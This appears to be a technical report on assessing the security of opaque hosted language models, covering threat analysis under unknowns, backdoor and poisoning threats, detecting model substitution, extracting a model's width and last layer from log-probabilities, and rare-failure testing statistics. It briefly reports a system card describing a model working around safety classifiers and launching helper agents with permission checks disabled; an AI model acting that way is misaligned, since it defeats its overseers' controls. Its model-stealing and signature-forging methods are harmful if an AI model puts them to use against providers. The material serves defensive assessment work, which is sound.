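ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. It assumes that whoever finds the attack writes instructions and shares them with everyone. ENISA admits that this is a worst case, since rival criminals may keep their methods to themselves. Knowledge needed to find the attack earns no further points when someone else repeats it. Under ENISA's point values, finding the refund attack would score about 15, of which 4 are for the secret architecture.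 Repeating it might score 2, for an ordinary computer. The formal total is the sum of the two, but once the instructions are on the internet, the retailer is protected only by the difficulty of repeating the attack, which scores 2. If the provider sends every customer the same model, the instructions would probably work against its other customers too.

ENISA calls the public relative a "sibling product", meaning one on the market that shares features with the product under test but has fewer protections. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has noticed that it would serve as a substitute, the secret still scores 2 points because an attacker has to make the connection. A company that, like Cursor, builds on an open-weight model without announcing it is in roughly this position.

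The Common Criteria warns that its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies, so the totals for Model A are only rough. The differences between the columns are more informative because they show that credit for secrecy depends on what the attacker doesn't know. An assessor with only a chat window has no evidence of what attackers do or don't know. ENISA requires an inspection of the developer's premises before evaluators accept that sensitive information is well protected. Without comparable evidence from Model A's provider, the assessor should give its architecture no points.

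A provider can inform the assessor without losing protection. ENISA's scheme requires evaluators to show first that they can protect confidential material, and secrets then shared with them keep their classification.

### A rule for setting depth

The following rule is a synthesis of all four sources, none of which proposes it on its own. The assessor sets the depth of the analysis according to how serious the consequences of a compromise would be. When something about the model is unknown, the assessor keeps the threats that depend on it on the list and assumes the worst case for each. The assessor's access to the model determines which of these threats they can test. Someone has to contain the rest, for instance by limiting what the model may do.

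The assessor can judge the consequences of an attack by assuming that the attacker chooses every word the model produces, and working out what would happen given the model's tools and the people who read its output. This requires almost no knowledge of the model. It depends on facts about the assessor's own organisation, such as who approves refunds, which are usually the easiest entries in the record to check.

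"Worst-case strength" means that the analysis assumes an attacker knows any fact the assessor doesn't. If the assessor doesn't know whether a flaw exists, the analysis assumes that it does and that an attacker has found it. The assessor removes a threat from the list only when evidence rules it out, and a provider's unsupported claim should never be enough. The evidence must be stronger when the potential harm is greater. For a system that could do moderate harm, a fact graded "documented" may be enough, but if the harm could be serious, the fact should be graded "checked".

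This answers the question of whether knowing less calls for less analysis or more. Let $L$ be the set of threats that the assessor's knowledge has not ruled out, and $T$ the set of threats that the assessor's access makes it possible to test. The threats that remain for containment are those in $L$ but not in $T$:

$$R = L \setminus T$$

Losing knowledge can add threats to $L$ but never removes any. Losing access can remove threats from $T$ but never adds any. Either loss leaves $R$ the same size or makes it larger. An assessor who knows less therefore has more threats to think through, and one with less access can settle fewer of them by testing. (Even for threats in $T$, a clean result may not be conclusive, because that depends on how thoroughly the assessor can search.)

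Under the rule, assessors who recorded Composer 2's base model as "unknown" would already have listed the threat of an attacker who holds the base model's weights. The later discovery that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 would therefore not have added a threat, though it may seem to. It allowed assessors to download Kimi K2.5 and test the threat, which moved it into $T$.

Under this rule, some opaque models need only a short analysis. For example, a model might suggest headlines to an editor, who reads each one before publishing it. The assessor still lists every unknown, but the worst result is a bad headline that the editor rejects, so each threat needs only a sentence and the whole analysis might take an afternoon. If the publisher later lets the model post headlines by itself, the assessor has to repeat the analysis in greater depth, even though the record of the model's design and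 training hasn't changed.

### The threats each unknown leaves open

| Unknown | Threats that stay on the list | Substitute check | What stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An attacker recognises the design or the base model and prepares attacks on a copy | Compare outputs with those of likely public models; try attacks prepared on several different surrogates | Whether the real design has a weakness that none of the surrogates shares |
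| Parameters | An insider or thief uses the weights to compute attacks; someone has placed a backdoor in them | Run the strongest attacks that queries allow; ask for an outside laboratory's tests with weight access on the same version | How much better an attacker with the weights would do, and whether a rare trigger exists |
| Training data | Someone planted harmful examples; the model reproduces private text that it was trained on | Ask for a list of sources; test whether particular texts were in the data; try to draw out memorised text | Any source or planted example that the assessor did not think to test for |
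| Serving setup | Hidden instructions, altered filters or a silent change of version make earlier tests invalid | Test through the interface that users will have; repeat a fixed set of inputs on a schedule; get notice of changes in the contract | Changes too small for those inputs to reveal, and what the provider stores |

Every substitute check is weaker than the missing fact would be, though the weaknesses differ. One successful attack from a surrogate proves that Model A is vulnerable, but if attacks from several surrogates all fail, the surrogates may just have been poor copies. A list of data sources helps the assessor decide what to look for, but even an accurate list doesn't show what an outsider may have written on a listed website before the provider collected it.

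The unknowns also affect one another. A hidden change to the serving setup can invalidate what the assessor has learned about every other unknown, since the provider may no longer serve the model the assessor studied.

### Model A and Model B

An attacker who controlled Model A's output could obtain refunds and read other customers' records. The retailer can count the money lost to refunds and perhaps recover it. Exposing the records is more serious because it can't be undone, although the refunds may attract more attackers. Anyone who can open the shop's chat window can try to take control of the output. Both consequences justify a deep analysis, and the retailer should want "checked" facts or firm containment for any threat that leads to them.

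The record leaves the base model and the parameters unknown, so the analysis has to assume an attacker who owns a copy of the model, or a close equivalent, and has practised on it for months. The assessor can test hostile messages through the interface, using the top five log-probabilities to spot near misses, but can't test attacks computed from the weights or search seriously for a backdoor. These threats belong to $R$, and the retailer would have to contain them outside the model, for example with software that opens only the logged-in customer's record.

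Model B's output goes into the company's code repositories. An attacker who controlled the model could insert a flaw that reaches the company's customers in the next release and might go unnoticed for years. This is arguably worse than anything Model A could do. The OCC's comparison of the simple agent with the drafting assistant applies here too. If Model B only explained code to programmers and could not write files, its record would look almost the same, but a much lighter analysis would be enough.

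Everyone, including the company, knows Model B's architecture and can get its weights, so secrecy adds nothing to its attack potential. But the assessor can carry out the same attacks as a well-informed outsider. Far more of the list is in $T$ than for Model A. The rest comes mainly from the two unknown data lines and the unchecked claim about the model's origin. The analysis has to assume that someone planted a backdoor, knows the trigger and can get it in front of the model, perhaps in a comment in an open-source library that the company uses. Access to the weights gives the assessor better ways to search for a backdoor but does not guarantee finding it, so a programmer who did not rely on Model B should review its changes before they go into a release.

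So the two analyses need similar depth, but the retailer puts most of its work into the refund and record systems around Model A, because those are the parts it can inspect and control. The software company can put much more effort into Model B itself.

### Whether the worst case rules out every opaque model

One objection is that no opaque model could pass this analysis. If the analysis assumes that attackers know whatever the assessor doesn't, and that every flaw the assessor can't exclude is present, Model A seems bound to fail before anyone runs a test. By the same reasoning, most commercial software would fail too, yet organisations routinely buy it without seeing the source code.

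The objection does not hold, because the rule requires the system to be acceptable as the organisation will use it and does not require the model itself to be secure. Similarly, evaluators under the Common Criteria may class a vulnerability as infeasible if something in the product's surroundings prevents anyone from exploiting it, even though the weakness remains. The standard gives the example of a device that an attacker would need to handle undetected for two weeks, in a building with regular patrols.

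The patrols in that example don't help if the attacker can reach the product over a network, and a chat service is open to the whole internet. Guarding access to Model A won't do much, so the retailer has to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Suppose that separate software caps automatic refunds at £40 each and 200 a day. Even an attacker with the weights, the training data and unlimited time could then take at most £8,000 a day, and the retailer can decide whether it could bear that loss until it noticed the attack. This limit holds regardless of the unknown lines in the record, as long as the cap works, and the retailer can test the cap because it owns that software.

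The worst-case assumption also applies only to what the assessor doesn't know. The assessor need not assume that every attacker is interested, or that the weights have already been stolen when there is good evidence that they are well protected. If a provider commissions a credible inspection of its security, the assessor can restore some of the credit for keeping the model secret. If it discloses its base model, the assessor can run a specific test instead of assuming a vague threat. Providers would have much less reason to do either if assessors treated opaque and transparent models the same.

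For some uses the objection is correct. If the retailer insisted on letting Model A search all customer records and issue refunds of any size without review, no outside limit would contain the threats that the assessor can't test. The same would be true of a model that directly controlled something dangerous, where a single wrong action could not be undone. An organisation in that position needs a model it can inspect, or a more limited use for the one it has.

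## Checking which model answers and how it is built

An assessor should first establish which model is answering, because test results apply only to the model that produced them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, sent the same harmful requests to Google's Gemini-2.5-flash through the official interface and three unofficial resellers. With one method of disguising the requests, the official answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' answers about 0.67. An assessor who tested through a reseller would have overestimated the model's resistance to this attack.

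A company may have ordinary reasons for serving something other than the advertised model. A smaller or quantised model is cheaper to run, and at busy times the company may divert requests to whichever model has spare capacity. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three occasions in 2025 when the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

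### Simple checks

An evaluator can ask the model what it is, but the answer may be unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) questioned several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer, but they gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually changed the answer.

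Another test makes both the interface and a local copy of the model choose the most likely token every time, then compares the texts. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and never got an exact match from any hosted service. Rounding differs between graphics processors and between serving programs, which can change the token chosen, and one different token early on changes the text that follows.

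Benchmark scores can expose a much weaker substitute, but often miss a similar one. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Zhang and colleagues found one reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" seemed to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions, but the gap was 11 points on competition mathematics, so whether a tester noticed the substitution would have depended on the benchmark.

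### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

A language model usually picks its tokens at random, so the assessor has to compare many answers at once. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers are likely to differ in distribution. The assessor collects one set from a trusted reference copy, such as the developer's published weights running on a local machine, and the other from the interface under test, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

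The best version of the test in their experiments counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Call this count $k$, the reference $P$ and the interface $Q$. The distance between them, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average count for two answers from the reference, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for two from the interface, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for one of each. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two interface answers at 14, and mixed pairs at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If the interface served the reference model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

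Even if the interface serves the reference model, the distance between their two sets of answers would rarely be exactly zero, so the assessor needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. The assessor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recompute the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the assessor concludes that the interface differs from the reference. When the interface does serve the reference model, this conclusion will be wrong about 5% of the time.

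Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and at most 50 tokens per answer. Across quantised and watermarked models, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test nearly always detected a swap to a different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. It also detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. It could do so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were snippets of Wikipedia, so an assessor doesn't have to guess the subject of the fine-tuning.

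In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one company's interface), all offering Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They accepted Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as faithful. Eleven endpoints differed from both, including every one of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-turbo was. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. Each audit cost a dollar or less, and the test is public, so others can repeat the audit.

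A failed test does not prove dishonesty, since the company may have made a mistake in its serving software or quantised the model without mentioning it. In either case, results from Meta's weights may not hold for the endpoint, which matters more to a security assessor than the cause.

### Partial and selective substitution

Cai and colleagues got much worse results from the same test. Its power stayed below 20% against 8-bit versions of smaller models. For larger models, they supposed that a company sends only some requests to the 8-bit version. When it sent one request in five there, the test did no better than chance. The low figures for small models are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found the test strong against 8-bit weights. Before relying on the test, an assessor with a reference copy should quantise that copy and check whether the test can tell the quantised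 version from the original with the prompts and sample size they plan to use.

A dishonest company could also recognise the audit from well-known benchmark questions or repeated prompts, then send those requests to the real model and all others to a cheaper one. The two-sample test works with any prompts, so the assessor can use prompts typical of the intended use and spread them among ordinary requests.

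The rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues, is an alternative that avoids repeating prompts to the interface. For each prompt, the assessor takes one answer from the interface and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy's scores to rank the interface's answer among them. If both are the same model, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly. If the company also reveals the random seed it used to pick tokens, the assessor can repeat the draw locally and expect almost the same text, which makes a substitute model much easier to detect.

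An assessor with score access can compare the interface's log-probabilities directly with those of the reference copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only check, and sensitive enough to detect quantisation. The comparison is not exact, because the same weights gave slightly different scores on different graphics processors and with different serving programs.

### Resold interfaces

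Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model, but if a reseller supplies the model, the assessor can compare its answers with those from the developer's own interface. This check matters because there is a large market in unofficial access, especially where developers do not sell directly. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 research papers, 15 of them run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity.

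They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to audit eight models on each of three of the services. The tool sends a fixed set of questions and finds which model in a library of known models gives the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. On two services, the model advertised as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

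Some of the 11 mismatches may be errors by the tool rather than fraud. One service's "GPT-5-mini" matched GPT-5, and another's "GPT-4o-mini" matched GPT-4o, but a reseller has little reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of which served the advertised model. The tool wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. The two-sample test missed substitutes 19% of the time. These figures cover only three kinds of substitution, and real resellers may use ones that are harder to detect.

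A fingerprint can also identify the right model but fail to detect a change large enough to invalidate a security test. For Gemini-2.5-flash, the fingerprints matched the advertised model at all three services, and at two of them the match was about as close as could be expected. Yet on medical exam questions the official interface scored 84% and each reseller about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. The assessor should therefore also compare behaviour on the task that matters.

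*KBF* (2026), short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", uses factual questions near the limit of what a model can answer. Questions about common facts don't distinguish models because nearly all of them answer correctly, and on very obscure facts even the reference model gives inconsistent answers. With the official interfaces as references, the method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial of 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixed substitution by estimating the proportion of requests that a reseller diverts to another model.

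A service can also provide the right model but change something else. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about auditing how much reasoning effort an interface applies, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) covers tool permissions and billing at resellers. Tool permissions matter most for security, since a reseller handles everything that passes between the customer's software and the model.

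### Changes over time

If the customer buys a closed model directly from its developer, the assessor has no independent reference to compare it with. The assessor can still check whether the model closely resembles a public one. This check might have exposed the undisclosed base model in a case like Cursor's Composer 2. Special hardware or cryptography would give stronger proof of the model's identity, but both need the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the assessor can still check whether the interface is serving the same model as before.

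Chauvin and colleagues do this very cheaply by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply, and recording the log-probabilities that come with it. These fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. So they collect several replies from each of two periods, average the log-probability of each token within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Suppose the interface returns log-probabilities for two tokens, which averaged −0.30 and −1.90 last week and −0.42 and −1.60 this week. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.30, and their mean is 0.21. Shuffling the replies between the two weeks, as in the two-sample test, shows whether 0.21 is more than chance would produce.

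They tested this method's sensitivity on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but was less able to detect LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents per endpoint, compared with $146 for the text-based test of Gao and colleagues, which was much less sensitive.

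They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers could not confirm the suspected changes, and set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

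The method can't tell whether a change comes from a new model or a new graphics processor, and a company that recognised the letter "x" as a monitoring query could store the old reply and keep returning it. It is best used as an alarm, with the assessor recording a baseline on the day the security tests begin and repeating some of those tests if the scores shift.

| Check | What the interface must return | What the assessor compares it with | Main gap |
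|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Text | Answers from a local copy or the official interface | Small or occasional substitutions |
| Rank-based test | Text | Scores from a local copy | Impossible without the weights |
| Direct score comparison | Log-probabilities | Scores from a local copy | Impossible without the weights; scores vary with hardware |
| Fingerprinting | Text | A library of known models | Models missing from the library; altered behaviour in the right model |
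| Change tracking | Log-probabilities | The same interface at an earlier date | Whether the model was the right one to begin with |

### What scores reveal about the network

Log-probabilities also contain some information about how the provider built the model. The last layer of a language model turns a list of numbers, the hidden vector, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's hidden width. It is usually much smaller than the vocabulary: the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. If $h$ is the hidden vector and $W$ the matrix of weights in the last layer, the logits are

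$$z = Wh.$$

Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each prompt produces a different hidden vector, which the provider keeps secret, and five logits, which the assessor can see.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 3, −1) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −1, 2) |
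| Third | (0, 5) | (0, 5, 5, −5, 5) |

The third row of logits is exactly twice the second minus the first. An assessor who had seen the first two rows, and only the 0 and the 5 at the start of the third, could have calculated the other three numbers. The same is true of every later prompt. The five logits vary in only two independent directions, rather than five, because the model calculates all of them from two hidden numbers. By counting these directions, the assessor learns that the width is two without seeing $W$ or any hidden vector.

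In general, let $Q$ be a table with one column of logits for each of $n$ prompts, and $H$ a table of the hidden vectors. Then $Q = WH$, and the rank of $Q$, the number of independent directions among its columns, cannot exceed the width. As the assessor adds prompts, the rank rises until it reaches the width. In a real model, rounding errors add slight variation in every other direction, so the assessor measures how much the logits vary in each direction and looks for a sudden drop.

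The argument also works with log-probabilities, because subtracting the average of each column removes the constant by which they differ from the logits.

### Widths recovered from production models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. Their estimate was exact or off by one for five of them. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768, they got 757, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

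The researchers then tested five of OpenAI's hosted models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining these features, the researchers could work out the score of any token. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they calculated for all five models were correct, and asked them to withhold two.

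| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently measured the width of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but estimated the true width as 4,096. They reasoned that widths are usually powers of two and that a few hundred corrupted replies would have inflated the measurement. From 4,096 they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time. The estimate of 4,096 is doubtful, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power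 of two. The measurement is good evidence that the width was no more than about 4,650, but the exact width and the parameter count are conjecture.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted logit bias. Sources disagree about how much access remains. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. Two months later, Chauvin and colleagues reported that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These endpoints included all of xAI's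 available models, so the October claim seems too strong. Either report could be out of date by now, but a single request shows what a given interface returns.

Where the method still works, the assessor can use it to check a provider's claim. Suppose a provider states that it built its model on a public one with a width of 8,192, but the measured width is 5,120. Either the provider changed the network substantially or the claim is false. A matching width is much weaker evidence, since unrelated models often share one. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B, for example, come from different developers and both have a width of 4,096. A provider can also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 appear 1,024 wide by adding random noise in extra dimensions, with almost no effect on its predictions.

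### Output signatures

The directions in which the logits can vary identify a model much better than the number of directions does. In the toy model, all possible logit vectors lie in one plane inside a five-dimensional space. A second model of width two would almost certainly have a different plane. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) compared one output from a small open model with the planes (strictly, the higher-dimensional equivalents) of several models. The output fitted only the plane of the exact version that had produced it, not those of the versions saved shortly before and after in training.

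Comparing the model's logits, and the plane they lie in, with earlier measurements can help explain a change that monitoring has detected. If the logits have changed but the plane has not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the network. If both have changed, the provider has probably fine-tuned the whole model. A provider can also disguise an open-weight model by fine-tuning it slightly, so an assessor who finds no match with a public model cannot rule out that the provider started from one.

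A company could also forge this signature by collecting enough of a rival's outputs to work out the plane and adjusting its own scores to fit. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues describes a signature that is harder to forge. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so it lies on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse, which contains every set of logits from that model. In tests with four open-weight models, each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

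Forging an ellipse requires far more data than forging a plane. The number of outputs required grows with the square of the model's width, and the number of calculations grows with the sixth power. At 2025 prices, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, the calculations for the 70-billion-parameter model would also take thousands of years. These figures apply only to known methods, and someone may still find a faster one.

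The check is quick, but whoever runs it needs the ellipse. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the ellipse from the weights, so anyone can also forge it. For a closed model, the provider would have to give it to the assessor or a trusted third party. The check also needs scores for a large part of the vocabulary, which an interface that returns only the five highest scores doesn't provide directly.

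### What the last layer leaves out

A model's width does not determine its number of layers or whether it has a mixture-of-experts design, so models of the same width can differ greatly in total size.

Even the last layer is only partly recoverable. In the toy model, the provider could double the first column of $W$ and halve the first number in every hidden vector, and the logits would stay exactly the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix $G$,

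$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h).$$

Nobody can tell $W$ from $WG$ using the outputs alone. The ellipse narrows the possibilities to rotations and reflections of the true matrix, but no further. So when Carlini and colleagues report recovering a last layer almost perfectly, they mean up to a transformation of this kind.

The layers below the last one are even more ambiguous. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network with one more layer under the last. In that layer's first matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never exercised them. The proportion would be different in a real model, since this network was very small and its inputs were deliberately restricted. Khilar also widened the layer from 32 units to 34 by adding two that cancelled each other out, and the outputs stayed the same. This would work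 in a model of any size, so two different architectures can give identical answers to every possible query. Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer.

With text-only access, the assessor learns far less. If the interface allows logit bias but doesn't return log-probabilities, the assessor can still recover the scores by adjusting each token's bias until the model just begins to choose it, but this takes about ten times as many queries. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) knew of no method that recovers the full scores when an interface offers neither logit bias nor log-probabilities. The assessor could estimate the probabilities by running the same prompt many times, but a token with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once in a million runs, and the rank argument needs accurate scores for thousands of tokens, many at least that unlikely.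 A text-only assessor can compare the model with known ones, but has to treat most of the architecture as unknown.

### The same information in an attacker's hands

Any customer can make these measurements, including an attacker. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the benefits of such checks outweigh the risks to providers. This is reasonable if an attacker learns only the width. The risk is greater when the provider has built on an open-weight model without naming it, because an attacker can use the width to narrow the list of candidates and may be able to identify the right one from the output plane, then practise attacks on it.

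Scores can also reveal information about the input. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used log-probabilities to reconstruct a model's prompt, which could include instructions that the provider meant to keep hidden. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's scores could often predict details of the input that the query had not asked about. The classifiers did better than chance even with only the top 20 scores.

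A provider that stops returning scores closes these routes to attackers but also removes the assessor's most sensitive checks. The threat analysis should not treat the model's width as secret when the assessor can still measure it through the public interface, even if the provider has never disclosed it.

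## How many queries to run and what a clean result proves

Once the assessor has some assurance about which model is answering, the next step is to send it test inputs and count the failures. A failure is any outcome of concern in the threat analysis, such as a reply that reveals another customer's record. The count is often zero, and the assessor then has to decide how much that rules out.

### The 3/n bound

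Suppose that every query has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, and that the queries are independent. The probability that $n$ queries all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

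$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean queries, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate could be much lower, even zero. But if a service handles a million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures a day, and the test can't exclude that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the assessor needs about three million clean queries.

The price of a query depends on the model and the length of the messages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's launch. At those prices, a query with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3 cents.

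| Clean queries | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests | Cost at 3 cents a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $90 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $900 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $9,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $90,000 |

It makes sense to base the number of queries on how much harm the organisation can tolerate. If a service gets $D$ requests a day and the organisation can tolerate $T$ failures a day, the test needs about $3D/T$ clean queries. For a small service with 10,000 requests a day and a limit of one failure a month, that would be 900,000 queries, costing $27,000 at the same price.

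Paying people to grade the answers can cost more than running the queries. A person who judged one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours to grade three million, so in practice a program has to do most of the grading, and it will miss some failures. If it catches a fraction $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. With a grader that misses half the failures, 3,000 clean results support a bound of 0.2%.

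A single failure raises the bound only to about 4.7/n, but it proves that the model can fail this way. The assessor should therefore never dismiss it as a fluke and restart the count.

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size can miss them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, or launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found these in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at a rate of 0.01%, an assessor who sent 3,000 similar requests would have only a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

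### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats the test queries as random draws from the requests that the model will get in use. Few test sets are like that. An assessor who writes 30 prompts and runs each 100 times has made 3,000 queries but tested only 30 independent prompts. If none fails, up to about 10% of the prompts in real use could still cause failures. The best source of test inputs is usually the organisation's own record of past requests.

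A test can also be realistic but differ from the setting where the organisation later uses the model. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch and gives the example of a cybersecurity test that the model takes for real work.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they look for messages that make the model fail, rather than choosing at random, and adapt when one doesn't work. A backdoor is the extreme case, because an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one query. If the trigger is three specific tokens in a row and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ possible triggers. If the assessor sends three million prompts of 1,000 random tokens each, the prompts contain about three billion three-token sequences, and so have roughly a three-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

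Each result also holds only for the settings that produced it. If the test software always picks the most likely token, it will never show a failure that users would see one time in twenty under random sampling. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count of clean queries to zero. Anthropic serves Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from identical weights with different safeguards, so a clean result for one may not hold for the other.

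Some queries may never reach the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged testers' prompts to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead in Anthropic's own apps, while the programming interface returned a refusal. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. These results are valid for the service as a whole, but an assessor who wants to know how the model would respond if a disguised request got past the filter has to exclude them from $n$.

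### How scores help

An assessor who sees only text learns from each query only whether the model failed. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure, 1,000 runs will all come back clean 37% of the time, and measuring the chance to within about 10% of its value takes around 100,000 runs. With score access, the assessor can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a particular bad answer to get that answer's probability directly. The result has almost no sampling noise, and it shows how close the model came to the bad answer even when it gave a good one.

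Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to predict failures that had not happened yet. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few queries where this is highest, and a larger set of queries will include worse ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that it tends to follow

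$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and they estimated the constants $C$ and $k$ by fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

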